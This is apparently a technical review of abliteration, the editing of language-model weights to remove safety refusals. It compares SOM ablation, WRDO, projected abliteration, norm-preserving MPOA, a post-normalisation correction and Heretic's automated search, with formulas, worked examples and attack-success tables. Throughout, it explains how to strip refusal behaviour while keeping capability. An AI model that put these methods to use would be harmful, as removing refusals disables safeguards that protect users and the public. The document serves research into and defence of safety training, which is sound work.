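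SOM ablation also had the advantage of a long search. The team ran up to 512 trials for each number of directions, with a judge model scoring the answers in every trial, but for the difference in means they chose only the layer. The search started at two directions, so there is no result for the best single direction from the map, which would have separated the benefit of searching from the benefit of removing more directions. A larger pool of candidates helped. On Llama-2-7B, the best four directions reached 35.1% on validation prompts when the map had nine prototypes and 54.7% when it had sixteen. The search may still have missed better combinations, because there are about 58 million ordered ways to choose seven directions from sixteen.

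The defended Mistral model was trained with Representation Rerouting, which redirects the internal states associated with harmful output. Removing the difference in means produced harmful answers to 8 of the 159 prompts, and removing five SOM directions produced them for 41. GCG and SAA, two attacks that optimise the text of each prompt, each succeeded on less than 2% of the prompts. SOM ablation still failed on almost three quarters of the prompts, so Brugere and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it "breaks" the defence. Success fell from 25.8% with five directions to 18.2% with seven. The SOM team attributes the plateau to the growing number of combinations to search, but damage to the model could also have caused it.

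The researchers also found that removing seven directions from Llama-2-7B reduced the distance between the mean harmful and harmless activations from 8.8 to 2.2 and made the harmful activations much less spread out. Across the models, a smaller spread was associated with higher attack success. But this is weak evidence about refusal, because removing any direction from a set of points can only bring them closer together at the layer where it is removed. Removing more directions would therefore tend to reduce the spread even if some of them were irrelevant to refusal.

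Winninger's experiments suggest that the method of finding the directions also matters. One of his baselines groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a separate difference in means for each group. With five directions, this baseline reached 91% on Qwen3 4B, against 92% for his own method, but only 37% on Qwen3 8B, against 73%. The extra directions in his method add to the first one but can't replace it, since removing only the extra ones made the edit much less effective.

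### The cost of each added direction

Young notes that each added direction removes capacity. A rank-k edit applies to every prompt, so it also affects other behaviour that uses the removed directions. Five directions are only about 0.3% of the 1,536 dimensions in Qwen2.5-1.5B's residual stream, but this percentage understates the damage if the model uses those directions heavily. In the first example, removing two of three directions removed two thirds of the squared length of h.

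Each new direction usually adds less benefit than the ones before it. On Qwen3 8B, Winninger's fourth and fifth directions together added about a quarter as much attack success as the second and third. On Llama-3-8B, the second SOM direction brought attack success to 82.4%, and the next five together added less than 6 points. If later directions remove as much capacity as earlier ones, they add less attack success for the same loss of capacity.

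A fair test of several directions against one would compare edits that do equal damage to the model. *SOM Directions are Better than One* doesn't make this comparison, because it reports neither capability scores nor KL divergence for the edited models. Petrov wrongly credits it with showing a lower KL divergence at the same level of refusal removal. Petrov's own SOM edits stopped the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 from refusing any of ten test prompts, in the best cases with a KL divergence of about 0.005. These results can't show that more directions helped, because there is no single-direction edit to compare them with.

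Winninger's evidence is somewhat better. Qwen3 8B kept its MMLU score after he removed several directions, so attack success rose without a measurable loss of general knowledge. But he didn't adjust the edits so that they damaged the model equally, and a test of knowledge can miss other kinds of damage.

Young comes closest to a controlled comparison of SOM ablation with single-direction edits, although his main question was whether newer models resist abliteration better than older ones. He gave each method the same prompts and number of search trials, and accepted only edits with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1. This cap makes the edits comparable only in first-token divergence, and Young found that a low divergence did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

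### Combining many directions into one

An edit can also use many prompt-specific directions without removing more than one from each layer. Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026), in *WRDO*, compute a separate direction rᵢ for each of 128 harmful prompts by subtracting the harmless mean from that prompt's activation and scaling the result to length one. They then learn a weight wᵢ for each and combine them:

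r = (w₁r₁ + … + w₁₂₈r₁₂₈) / ‖w₁r₁ + … + w₁₂₈r₁₂₈‖

The weights can be negative, which lets the search reach more directions. For example, combining (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with weights 1 and −0.6 gives (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to unit length, which is at right angles to the second direction. Each layer has its own rᵢ, but all layers share the weights. The edit then removes the combined direction from each layer in the usual way, so the edit has rank one.

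A judge's verdict on an answer has no gradient with respect to the weights, so both versions of the method try random variations of the weights and move towards those that produce more harmful answers. One version scores the variations by attack success alone. The other uses reinforcement learning and adds a penalty for KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts.

The results below are for the highest strength that Evseev and colleagues tested, which is 3 at one layer and fades to zero on either side. At strength 3, an edit reverses the component along r and doubles its size, rather than cancelling it. Heretic, which tunes a single-direction edit, and the direction learned by gradient descent use their own strengths instead. All figures are percentages, and the safety classifier WildGuard scored attack success.

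| Edit | Qwen3-8B-Base: attack success | MMLU | GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 67 | 84 | 0.3 | 53 | 67 |
| Difference in means | 81 | 23 | 0 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Heretic | 77 | 27 | 19 | 62 | 54 | 67 |
| Learned direction | 34 | 67 | 82 | 40 | 53 | 65 |
| WRDO without penalty | 91 | 51 | 0.4 | 89 | 50 | 64 |
| WRDO with penalty | 93 | 62 | 83 | 93 | 53 | 67 |

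The difference in means succeeded on 81% of prompts for the Qwen model but destroyed its ability to solve school mathematics problems. The Olmo results allow a fairer comparison because Heretic and WRDO with the penalty did roughly equal damage, at least on these benchmarks. Both left MMLU and GSM8K scores within a point of the unedited model's. WRDO's attack success was 31 points higher than Heretic's, and this gain came from choosing a better single direction. The Olmo result is also more relevant because the Qwen model is a base model, released before most of the training that teaches refusal.

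The learned weights account for most of the improvement. On Qwen3-8B-Base at strength 1, giving all 128 directions equal weight produced 8% attack success, compared with 91% for the weights learned with the penalty. WRDO also stayed ahead when a different classifier judged the edited chat models on HarmBench prompts, scoring 92% on Olmo against Heretic's 77%. This check is not fully independent, because HarmBench was one of the six sources of the team's prompts.

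Evseev and colleagues also reversed the method to restore refusals in a model whose refusals someone else had removed. Adding a learned direction cut attack success from 85% to below 2%, while adding the difference in means cut it only to 63%. These scores count only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would do just as well.

The team also compared WRDO with an edit that removes a refusal cone. The cone edit's success rate was higher by 3.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B-Base, while that of WRDO with the penalty was higher by 5.5 and 8.5 points on two OLMo models. On these three models, removing one carefully weighted direction per layer was about as effective as removing several.

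## Separating refusal from what harmless prompts share

WRDO finds a better direction by trying many weightings of the harmful prompts. An approach that needs less compute keeps the difference in means and subtracts the parts that it shares with harmless prompts.

Those parts get into the refusal direction because the subtraction cancels only what both sets of prompts have in equal amounts. If harmful prompts produce slightly more or less of the activity that all prompts share, the difference stays in the direction. Even a small difference can do damage, because ordinary activations are large along the shared part. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) compared the mean harmless activation with the mean of all activations at the last layer of three models. The absolute cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.99.

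### Projecting out the harmless mean

Projected abliteration removes this overlap before the edit. Let a be the harmless mean scaled to length one. The component of the refusal direction r along a is (r·a)a, and subtracting it leaves

p = r − (r·a)a

The result, p, is at right angles to a, since p·a = r·a − (r·a)(a·a) = 0. The edit then scales p to length one and ablates it instead of r.

Suppose the harmful mean is (5, 3) and the harmless mean is (4, 0). Their difference is (1, 3), which gives r = (0.316, 0.949) when scaled to length one. Scaling the harmless mean the same way gives a = (1, 0). A typical harmless activation, (4, 0), has a component of 1.265 along r, so plain ablation subtracts 1.265r = (0.4, 1.2) and moves the activation to (3.6, −1.2). Projected ablation first removes the part of r that lies along a. Since r·a = 0.316, this leaves p = (0, 0.949), or (0, 1) at length one.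 The harmless activation has no component along (0, 1), so it stays at (4, 0). The harmful mean moves from (5, 3) to (5, 0).

The guarantee covers only the harmless mean, not every harmless prompt. A harmless activation of (4, 1) would still lose its second coordinate. Each layer also has its own harmless mean, so applying the same p at a layer where that mean was (4, 2) would remove 2 units from the typical harmless activation there.

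### How good is the evidence for projection?

Lai (2025), an independent researcher, proposed the method that October in *Projected Abliteration*, a Hugging Face post. Lai measured refusal directions across the layers of Gemma 3 12B and found that they had a positive cosine similarity with the harmful mean and a negative one with the harmless mean. Lai interprets the refusal direction as combining a push towards refusing with a push away from complying, and argues that an edit should remove only the first, because training has already tuned how the model complies with harmless requests.

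If the harmless mean stays at (4, 0) but the harmful mean is (3, 3), the overlap is negative and r = (−0.316, 0.949). Plain ablation now sends both means to (3.6, 1.2). Harmless prompts gain 1.2 in the second coordinate, and harmful prompts keep 1.2 of their original 3. Projected ablation sends the means to (4, 0) and (3, 0). If the second coordinate drives refusal, plain ablation both disturbs harmless prompts and leaves some refusal in place.

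Lai's own test covered only one edited model, Gemma 3 12B. It answered harmful test prompts, but the post's text gives no refusal rates or benchmark scores. Lai also clipped extreme activation values before averaging, because conventional abliteration without clipping made the model's output ungrammatical, so it is unclear from the post how much of the improvement came from the projection.

In a comment under the post, the developer of an automated abliteration tool reported that adding the projection slightly worsened the tool's search results, as scored on refusals and KL divergence together. The developer also disputed the theory, arguing that instruction training pairs harmless prompts with compliance and harmful prompts with refusal, so it includes no examples of non-compliance other than refusal and gives a model little pressure to represent the two separately. This is a fair objection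 to Lai's interpretation, but the method doesn't depend on that interpretation. In the examples above, plain ablation disturbs harmless activations whatever the first coordinate represents. Dang and Ngo's cosine similarities also suggest that the harmless mean mostly reflects what all prompts share, rather than a disposition to comply.

For support, Lai cites *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Activations for these prompts grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mostly by whether the model refused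 at the second.

On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To test the directions' causal effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each prompt with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a push towards refusing could itself make "No" more likely.

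The finding supports projected abliteration only indirectly. It makes it plausible that a harmful-minus-harmless difference mixes several signals, but it separates two such differences by token position, whereas projected abliteration removes the harmless mean from one difference. Abliteration already takes its measurements at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. Lai reports that the edited Gemma still added disclaimers while complying, and takes this as confirmation that the model encodes harm separately. But plain ablation at the same position might have left the disclaimers too, so they are not evidence for projection over plain ablation.

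Dang and Ngo provide better evidence, although they edit a running model instead of its weights, and only after the last layer. They use the same projection, apart from rescaling each harmless activation before averaging. At the last layer they can calculate exactly what ablation does. The model turns its final activation h, which has d coordinates, into a list of scores ℓ, one for each possible next token. Ablating a unit direction u at strength s changes the scores to

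ℓ − s√d · cos(h, u) · f

up to a positive factor that doesn't affect which token scores highest. Here f is a fixed list of score changes that depends only on u and the model. The edit leaves a prompt alone only if its activation is at right angles to u. If harmless activations have a sizeable cosine with u, a lower strength reduces the disturbance to them but weakens the effect on harmful prompts by the same factor.

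In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine between harmless activations and the plain refusal direction was −0.28, and projection brought it to zero. Attack success, counting only fluent answers, rose from 10% to 57%, and the share of harmless prompts whose answers changed fell from 44% to 26%. In Gemma-2-9B, plain ablation made half of the answers collapse into repetition, and projection cut this to 1%. Both models were among those where plain ablation worked worst. Projection made little difference in models where the cosine was already near zero.

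An edit after the last layer can only adjust token scores, whereas abliteration across many layers can stop earlier layers from computing a refusal, so the size of these gains may not carry over to abliteration. Young's comparison of methods also doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because he tests it only together with norm preservation.

### Moving the zero point instead

Plain ablation treats a component of zero along r as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no such meaning, because typical activations are far from it. Their method keeps the direction r and measures refusal from the harmless mean μ. When used only to remove refusal, it is

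h' = h − ((h − μ)·r)r

In the example with means (5, 3) and (4, 0), the harmful mean differs from μ by (1, 3), which lies entirely along r, so the edit moves it to (4, 0). The harmless mean stays at (4, 0). Projected ablation would leave the harmful mean at (5, 0), with one extra unit in the first coordinate. The affine edit removes this unit too, which matters if it contributes to refusal. Lai's post lists that as one possibility, along with the shared component being a confound or statistical noise.

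The affine edit changes harmless activations that differ from the harmless mean more than projected ablation does. It moves a harmless activation of (5, 0) to (4.9, −0.3), because it still acts along r, while projected ablation leaves it unchanged. Dang and Ngo show that, in general, the affine edit removes on average 1/√(1 − ω²) times as much from harmful activations as projected ablation, where ω is the size of r·a. In the example, ω is 0.316 and the factor is 1.05, for removals of 3.16 and 3 units. On the models with high overlap, the affine edit changed the answers to 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than projected ablation did. At least at the last layer, the affine edit's extra effect on refusal is small, and its extra effect on harmless prompts can be large.

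The projection is also more practical for abliteration because the projected direction fits the usual formula for editing weights. The affine edit adds a constant vector to every activation, which multiplying by a matrix cannot do, so building it into the weights would require a separate bias term.

Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models, intervening at one layer near the middle of each. They mostly compared it with simply adding the refusal direction, not with ablating it. Their main evidence against plain ablation is that it made the RWKV model produce nonsense, which they illustrate with a single prompt. They found that plain ablation was an unusually strong intervention in that model, but not in Llama 2. The offset can therefore matter a great deal, though it is unclear from these tests how often it does. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for choosing refusal directions automatically,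 also stores the harmless mean as a reference point for each direction.

### Protecting chosen abilities

The harmless mean is one vector, and a refusal direction can overlap with mathematics or coding in ways that the average doesn't show. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, builds a separate direction for each ability or style to protect, such as logic, coding or the grammar of negative commands. Each is a difference in means between two small sets of prompts, typically 10 to 15 in each set. With these directions as the columns of a matrix A, the method finds the weights w that minimise

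‖r − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and ablates r − Aw, scaled to length one. The term Aw is the part of the refusal direction that the protected directions can predict, and λ, here a penalty rather than the strength of the edit, keeps the weights small. If A contained only the unit harmless mean and λ were zero, this would be projected abliteration. A positive penalty leaves some overlap. With r = (1, 3) before scaling and one protected direction (1, 0), the cleaned direction is (0, 3) at λ = 0 and (0.5, 3) at λ = 1.

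Cristofano compared the method with plain ablation on five models:

| Model | Refusal before edit (%) | Refusal, plain (%) | Refusal, cleaned (%) | KL divergence, plain | KL divergence, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.8 | 42 | 2 | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 95.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.097 | 0.018 |
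| Ministral-14B | 91.9 | 12 | 0 | 0.723 | 0.026 |

The reductions in divergence are very large, but the cleaning may not be responsible for all of them. Cristofano's full method also uses its own rule to set the strength of the edit and repeats the procedure on prompts that the model still refuses. The paper reports no run in which only the cleaning differs. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the concept directions together explained only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction on the first pass, so subtracting that part would leave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the original. Such a small rotation could still matter if ordinary activations are large along the part removed, but testing this would require a comparison at equal edit strength.

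The evidence on abilities is also incomplete. Cristofano measured the divergence on encyclopedia text instead of harmless requests. For mathematics and code, the paper reports how well the edited models predict the text of test problems, but not how many problems they solve. Their predictions either stayed about as good or improved. The paper gives these results only for the cleaned edit, so they can't show that plain ablation did worse.

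Subtracting protected directions also assumes that refusal doesn't depend on them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that plain ablation typically reduced four reasoning models' scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% of their original value. The researchers take this to mean that a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in these models as in ordinary chat models. If refusal and general ability share a component, preserving that component will also preserve some of the refusal.

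The same difficulty affects null-space constraints, which protect particular inputs instead of directions in the output. The idea comes from AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts stored in a model without disturbing others. In the version for abliteration that Young describes, a person runs the model on a set of prompts to preserve and collects the main directions of the resulting activations as the orthonormal columns of a matrix V. If ΔW is the planned change to a weight matrix, the constrained change is

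ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

For any input z in the span of V, (I − VVᵀ)z is zero, so the matrix gives the same output as before.

Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix and the direction to ablate is (0, 1). If V contains only (1, 0), the constrained edit leaves the input (4, 0) alone and turns (5, 3) into (5, 0), as intended. But if the preserved prompts also produce inputs such as (4, 1) and (4, −1), and V also includes (0, 1), the constrained change is zero for every input and the model refuses as before. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and V covers only some of them, so the constraint would usually block only part of the edit.

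Young raises this objection and thinks such overlap is likely in newer models, but he did not test the method. How much it blocks would depend on how many directions V contains, which the user has to choose. V protects little if it contains few directions, but adding more may protect refusal too.

### Matching the topics of the prompts

All of these methods correct the direction or the edit after measuring activations. Another option is to choose better harmless prompts. Abliteration tools usually contrast harmful requests with general-purpose ones on subjects such as cooking or travel, so the difference in means includes the difference in subject. Petrov expected that harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones would cancel that difference and leave a purer refusal direction.

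To test this, Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts to match each one. The harmless prompts for hacking covered subjects such as defensive security and network administration. For comparison, Petrov used the same method to extract directions from clusters with 400 general-purpose prompts instead. Petrov then edited each layer of Qwen 3.5 2B separately, at five strengths from 0.3 to 1.2. The matched prompts produced the nearly ineffective directions described earlier, while with the general-purpose prompts, editing any one of six layers eliminated all ten test refusals.

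Petrov explains the failure by attributing most of the length of the usual difference to topic. The matched difference was about ten times shorter, and removing it supposedly changed the activations by less than their natural variation. But this length has no effect in the standard edit, because the difference is rescaled to a vector r of length one. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) give the same edit. Length would matter if Petrov's program used the differences without rescaling them, which the paper doesn't specify. A difference ten times shorter would then make the edit a hundred times weaker, since the vector appears twice in rrᵀW, and the failure would come from the program rather than the prompts.

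That possibility doesn't easily explain the other version of the experiment, which replaced the matched directions with singular vectors. Singular vectors normally have length one, yet this version eliminated no refusals. Petrov also compared the singular vectors with activation differences between 18 further pairs of refused and answered prompts on the same topics. At layer 9, the singular vectors captured 80% of the refusal signal by Petrov's measure, against 86% for the directions from general-purpose prompts, so the matched directions weren't simply noise.

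Removing the topic component may instead be part of why the usual edit works. Petrov assumes that this component is inert, but removing it could make a dangerous subject harder for the model to recognise, and so make refusal less likely. The experiment doesn't test this, but it does show that a direction can align well with a refusal signal and still be a poor one to ablate. Dang and Ngo found something similar at the last layer, where the direction that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts was the least effective to ablate.

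The negative result comes from one small, unusual model in which about three quarters of the layers use a simplified form of attention. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) had more success with matched prompts on a Qwen and a GLM model. It paired five or six refused requests with harmless writing requests of the same form and subject area, and accepted a direction only if adding it made the model refuse the harmless requests. Several directions passed in each model, so matching does not always cancel the signal that controls refusal. However, this criterion tests whether a direction can cause refusal, while Petrov's matched directions failed to remove refusal.

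## Keeping the size of the weights unchanged

Removing a refusal direction also changes the lengths of the weight rows. Norm preservation keeps those lengths unchanged. Lai proposed it in November 2025, two weeks after projected abliteration, which refines the direction itself. Many current edits combine the two.

### How ablation changes row lengths

Ablating r turns row i of a matrix W, written wᵢ, into

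wᵢ' = wᵢ − rᵢp, where p = rᵀW

For an input z, the component of the matrix's output along r is p·z. Ablation subtracts p from each row, multiplied by that row's entry in r. This reduces the sum of the squared row lengths by exactly ‖p‖², so the matrix as a whole shrinks, but a single row can still grow. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the rows are (1, 0) and (−2, 0), then p = (−1, 0), and ablation lengthens the first row from 1 to 1.6 and shortens the second from 2 to 1.2.

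These changes could matter because of how a transformer combines its layers. Most designs rescale the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to each block, then add the block's output to the stream. The stream's overall length therefore has little effect on the next block, but the relative sizes of the layers' outputs matter. If an edit shrinks one layer's output, that output has less influence relative to the others. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen argue that interventions on a running model should preserve norms too, and they rotate activations instead of adding or ablating a direction.

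Ablation should shrink a typical matrix very little. If the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, a direction with an average share of a matrix's output accounts for 1/5,120 of the total squared length, or about 0.02%. Ablation would remove a tenth of the total only if the matrix put about 500 times that share along r. However, the loss can be concentrated in a few rows if r has a few very large entries. This is a realistic concern for Gemma 3 12B, because Lai had to clip the model's extreme activation values to measure a refusal direction.

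### What comes back when the lengths are restored

Norm preservation rescales each row to its original length after the edit. In the earlier example, where W is the two-by-two identity matrix and r = (0.6, 0.8), ablation leaves the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Dividing each by its length, 0.8 or 0.6, gives

(0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6)

Both rows have length 1 again, but the matrix can once more write along r. Its new p is 0.6 · (0.8, −0.6) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.16, 0.12), which has length 0.2. The length of p was 1 before the edit and 0 after ablation alone.

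Ablation makes the rows' contributions along r cancel, and stretching the rows by different factors upsets the cancellation. If r had two equal entries, both rows would shrink by the same factor, and restoring their lengths would not bring back any of the component along r. With a lopsided direction such as r = (0.995, 0.1), ablation shortens the first row to a tenth of its length and barely changes the second, and restoring both lengths returns p to almost 0.9. Norm preservation can therefore undo the most ablation in models with the most uneven shrinkage, which are also the models where it has the most to repair.

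In the example with r = (0.6, 0.8), the part that returns comes from inputs at right angles to r, so it isn't simply the old refusal signal. The original matrix copied the input r straight to its output, and the restored matrix still turns that input into zero. Plain ablation leaves the input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r, unchanged. The restored matrix turns it into (1, −1), which is longer and has a component of −0.2 along r.

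Rescaling the rows conflicts with the harmless projection, which is meant to leave typical harmless activity unchanged. If the typical harmless output is (0.8, −0.6), rescaling changes it.

With only two rows, no edit can satisfy both aims. A matrix that writes nothing along r must have 0.6w₁ = −0.8w₂, which makes its first row a third longer than its second. A matrix with thousands of rows can usually satisfy both, but one round of ablating and rescaling does not generally find a solution. In practice, the edit keeps the rows at their original size but does not completely remove r.

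### From biprojection to MPOA

Lai's first attempt to improve on *Projected Abliteration* was biprojection, which also removes the direction's component along the harmless mean of the edited layer. That mean can differ from the one at the layer where the direction was measured. In the earlier example, the direction is (0, 1) and the edited layer's harmless mean is (4, 2). Subtracting the overlap and scaling to length one gives (−0.447, 0.894). This new direction is at right angles to (4, 2), so ablating it leaves that layer's harmless mean unchanged.

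Some refusals came back with this change, Lai reports in *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025), a post on Hugging Face. Lai later attributes this to self-repair, in which other layers compensate for an ablated one. The post cites McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that this compensation restored about 70% of the original computation. But self-repair should also have worked against Lai's earlier edits, so it doesn't by itself explain why refusals returned with the second projection. The second projection also rotates the direction, and the part it removes may have helped to produce refusals at the receiving layers. Lai didn't separate these explanations.

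The next version added norm preservation. It divides each row of W by its length, ablates the direction from these unit rows, rescales them to length one, and multiplies each by its original length. Lai argues that ordinary abliteration changes both the direction and the length of each row, and that only the change of direction should be needed to remove refusal.

Magnitude-preserving orthogonal ablation, or MPOA, is the usual name for combining harmless projection with norm preservation. Scaling the rows to unit length first stops long rows from dominating the calculation, but multiplying them by their original lengths afterward disturbs the cancellation a second time. If the first row of the identity matrix in the example had length 2, MPOA would leave p with a length of 0.4, compared with 1.44 before the edit. It would therefore keep 28% of the original length, up from 20% when the rows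 were equally long.

The subtraction is a rank-1 modification, but rescaling each row by its own factor generally gives the total change a higher rank. The post's statement that the ablation remains rank-1 is therefore true only of the subtraction. This matters for tools that store an edit as a low-rank addition to the original weights. Young ran MPOA in Heretic, which allows the addition a rank of 3, and he notes that this restores the row lengths only approximately.

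### One model, one leaderboard

Lai tested the norm-preserving version on Gemma 3 12B, at full strength and across many layers, and reported scores from the public UGI Leaderboard. Lai treats the UGI score as a measure of how uncensored a model is and NatInt as a measure of reasoning.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | UGI | NatInt |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Standard abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
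| Biprojection with norm preservation | 32.61 | 21.33 |

The two edits score almost the same on UGI, which supports part of Lai's argument because it suggests that abliteration does not work by shrinking the rows. The evidence for better capability comes from NatInt, where the new edit scored 2.69 points above standard abliteration and 2.61 above the unedited model. Standard abliteration had lost only 0.08 points on this benchmark, so there was little loss to recover.

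Lai suggests that removing safety constraints may have released reasoning ability that safety training had suppressed. Standard abliteration raised UGI by nearly as much but did not raise NatInt, so this explanation holds only if the cruder edit also released some reasoning ability and destroyed about the same amount. The post reports no repeated runs or margins of error, and a difference this size on one model may be noise. It also reports no scores for biprojection without norm preservation, so readers can't tell from the table which of the changes helped.

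Lai also lists what worked poorly. Editing a single layer was not enough. Removing each layer's own refusal direction from that layer did worse than taking directions from a few well-chosen layers and removing each from a block of neighbouring layers. Lai could not say why. Intermediate calculations at 16-bit precision gave worse results than at 32-bit, which Lai links to the wide range of activation sizes in this model.

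Reflection, the idea behind Lai's later method ORBA (March 2026), is another way to avoid shrinkage. A plain reflection subtracts the component along r twice, replacing W with (I − 2rrᵀ)W. For example, the output (2, 1), whose component along r = (0.6, 0.8) is 2, becomes (−0.4, −2.2). Its length is still 2.24, but its component along r is now −2. A plain reflection therefore keeps the size of every output but reverses the refusal component without shrinking it.

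### Models that rescale each layer's output

Post-normalisation is the rescaling that brings back part of an ablated direction in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, and the newer Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 use it too. It divides a block's output o by its root-mean-square size, rms(o), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. With these factors on the diagonal of a matrix Γ, the stream receives

Γo / rms(o)

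and the component of this vector along r is (Γr)·o / rms(o). Ordinary abliteration makes r·o zero, but the stream stays clear of r only if (Γr)·o is zero. The two conditions coincide when all the factors are equal. Otherwise part of the refusal direction leaks through, as in the earlier example where factors of 1 and 2 left a component of −0.48.

Dividing by rms(o) also weakens the case for preserving norms in these models. If an edit shrinks a block's whole output by 10%, the division cancels the change, and only changes in the rows' relative lengths can reach the stream. Young's account of his method indicates that Gemma 3, the model in Lai's one test, has the same normalisation, so it already corrects for overall shrinkage but not for uneven shrinkage.

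To measure how much the leak matters, Young built a corrected version of MPOA. It replaces the usual subtraction with

W' = W − λabᵀW, where b = Γr and b·a = 1

At λ = 1, this makes b·o zero for every output. In the example with factors 1 and 2, b is (0.6, 1.6). Dividing each entry of r by its factor gives a = (0.6, 0.4), and b·a is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as required. The output (2, 1) has b·o = 2.8, so the edit changes it to (2, 1) − 2.8 · (0.6, 0.4) = (0.32, −0.12). Multiplying each entry by its factor then gives (0.32, −0.24), which has no component along r.

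Many of the learned factors in real models are close to zero, and dividing by them would make some entries of the vector a very large. Young therefore adds a small constant to the calculation. If the factors have a typical size of 1, plain division by a factor of 0.01 would multiply the corresponding entry of r by 100, before the final scaling that sets b·a to 1. Adding the constant reduces that multiplier to about 1.

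He also limits the restoration of row lengths to changes that write nothing along b, so it can't bring the direction back. In the earlier identity-matrix example, this restriction would leave rows of length 1.12 and 0.84 instead of 1 and 1. The corrected edit therefore prioritizes complete removal over exact row lengths, whereas MPOA does the opposite.

Young searched for the best settings of MPOA and of the corrected version on each of the four models, as part of a larger comparison of methods and releases. An automatic judge then counted refusals on harmful prompts that the search had not used.

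| Model | Refusal, unedited (%) | Refusal, MPOA (%) | Further reduction with correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 45.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 40.4 | 19.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 65.0 | 7.5 |

Refusal fell on all four models, and by about half on Gemma-4-31B, so the leak was probably one reason MPOA worked poorly there. The leak explains much less on Olmo-3.1-32B, which still refused more than half of the prompts after the correction.

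Each of the smaller reductions is uncertain on its own because it comes from a single run of the search. When Young repeated searches on two smaller models with a different random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points. Agreement across all four models is better evidence than any single difference. Young also checked the correction only in the edited weights, and did not measure how much of the direction entered the residual stream while the models ran.

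The correction badly damaged two models. Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4 points across five capability benchmarks, and OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1. The largest average loss among the 42 models that Young edited without the correction was 4.2 points. Programming scores fell most. Gemma-4-31B lost 53 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, and 33.6 on MBPP, another programming test. It lost about 10 points each on instruction following and general knowledge, while its school mathematics score hardly changed. Both models had met the search's limit on first-token KL divergence.

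Young did not test what caused this damage. The correction makes its largest changes in coordinates with small factors. These changes have little direct effect on the stream, but they can increase rms(o), which would make the model scale down everything else in that block's output. If that is the cause, the correction for the leak has reintroduced the kind of shrinkage that norm preservation was meant to prevent. The damage also makes the drop in refusals on Gemma-4-31B harder to interpret, since a badly impaired model may fail to refuse for reasons other than the loss of its refusal direction.

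## Choosing layers and strengths by automated search

MPOA and its corrected version both need a strength λ for each layer they edit, and their formulas don't determine its value. Heretic, which Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025, chooses the strengths by automated search. In Young's tests, it tried about a hundred settings on each model and measured the effects of each. Several research teams have used Heretic as a baseline or as an attack to defend against.

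### From one strength to a curve

The simplest edit applies the same strength λ to every layer, which is crude because layers differ in how much they contribute to refusal. Suppose that in a ten-layer model only layers 6 to 8 write much of the refusal signal, and that stopping it takes λ = 1. Editing every layer at λ = 1 also removes whatever else the other seven layers write along the refusal direction, without reducing refusal any further. Lowering λ to protect those layers would leave some of the refusal signal in layers 6 to 8.

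Giving each layer its own strength would avoid this, but there would be too many strengths to choose. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with two edited matrices each, so it would need 128 strengths. Even with two possible values for each, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

Heretic instead describes the strengths by a curve over depth, defined by four numbers: the peak strength, the layer where the peak occurs, the minimum strength, and the distance from the peak at which the curve reaches that minimum. The strength decreases linearly from the peak to the minimum and is zero beyond that distance. In the ten-layer model, with a peak of 1 at layer 7 and a minimum of 0.2 at a distance of four layers, layers 6 and 8 get 0.8, layers 5 and 9 get 0.6, layers 4 and 10 get 0.4, layer 3 gets 0.2, and layers 1 and 2 are unchanged.

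The attention and MLP matrices have separate curves, so eight numbers specify the edit for the whole model, regardless of how many layers it has. The search can also set the MLP curve to zero, which limits the edit to the attention matrices.

Two further settings control the direction. The first sets whether each layer uses its own direction or all layers share one. The second sets the position a shared direction comes from, which can fall between two layers. Position 12.3, for example, gives a blend of the directions from layers 12 and 13, weighted towards layer 12. MPOA has ten settings in total. Young's version of SOM ablation has an eleventh, which sets how quickly the strength declines from the first direction removed to the last.

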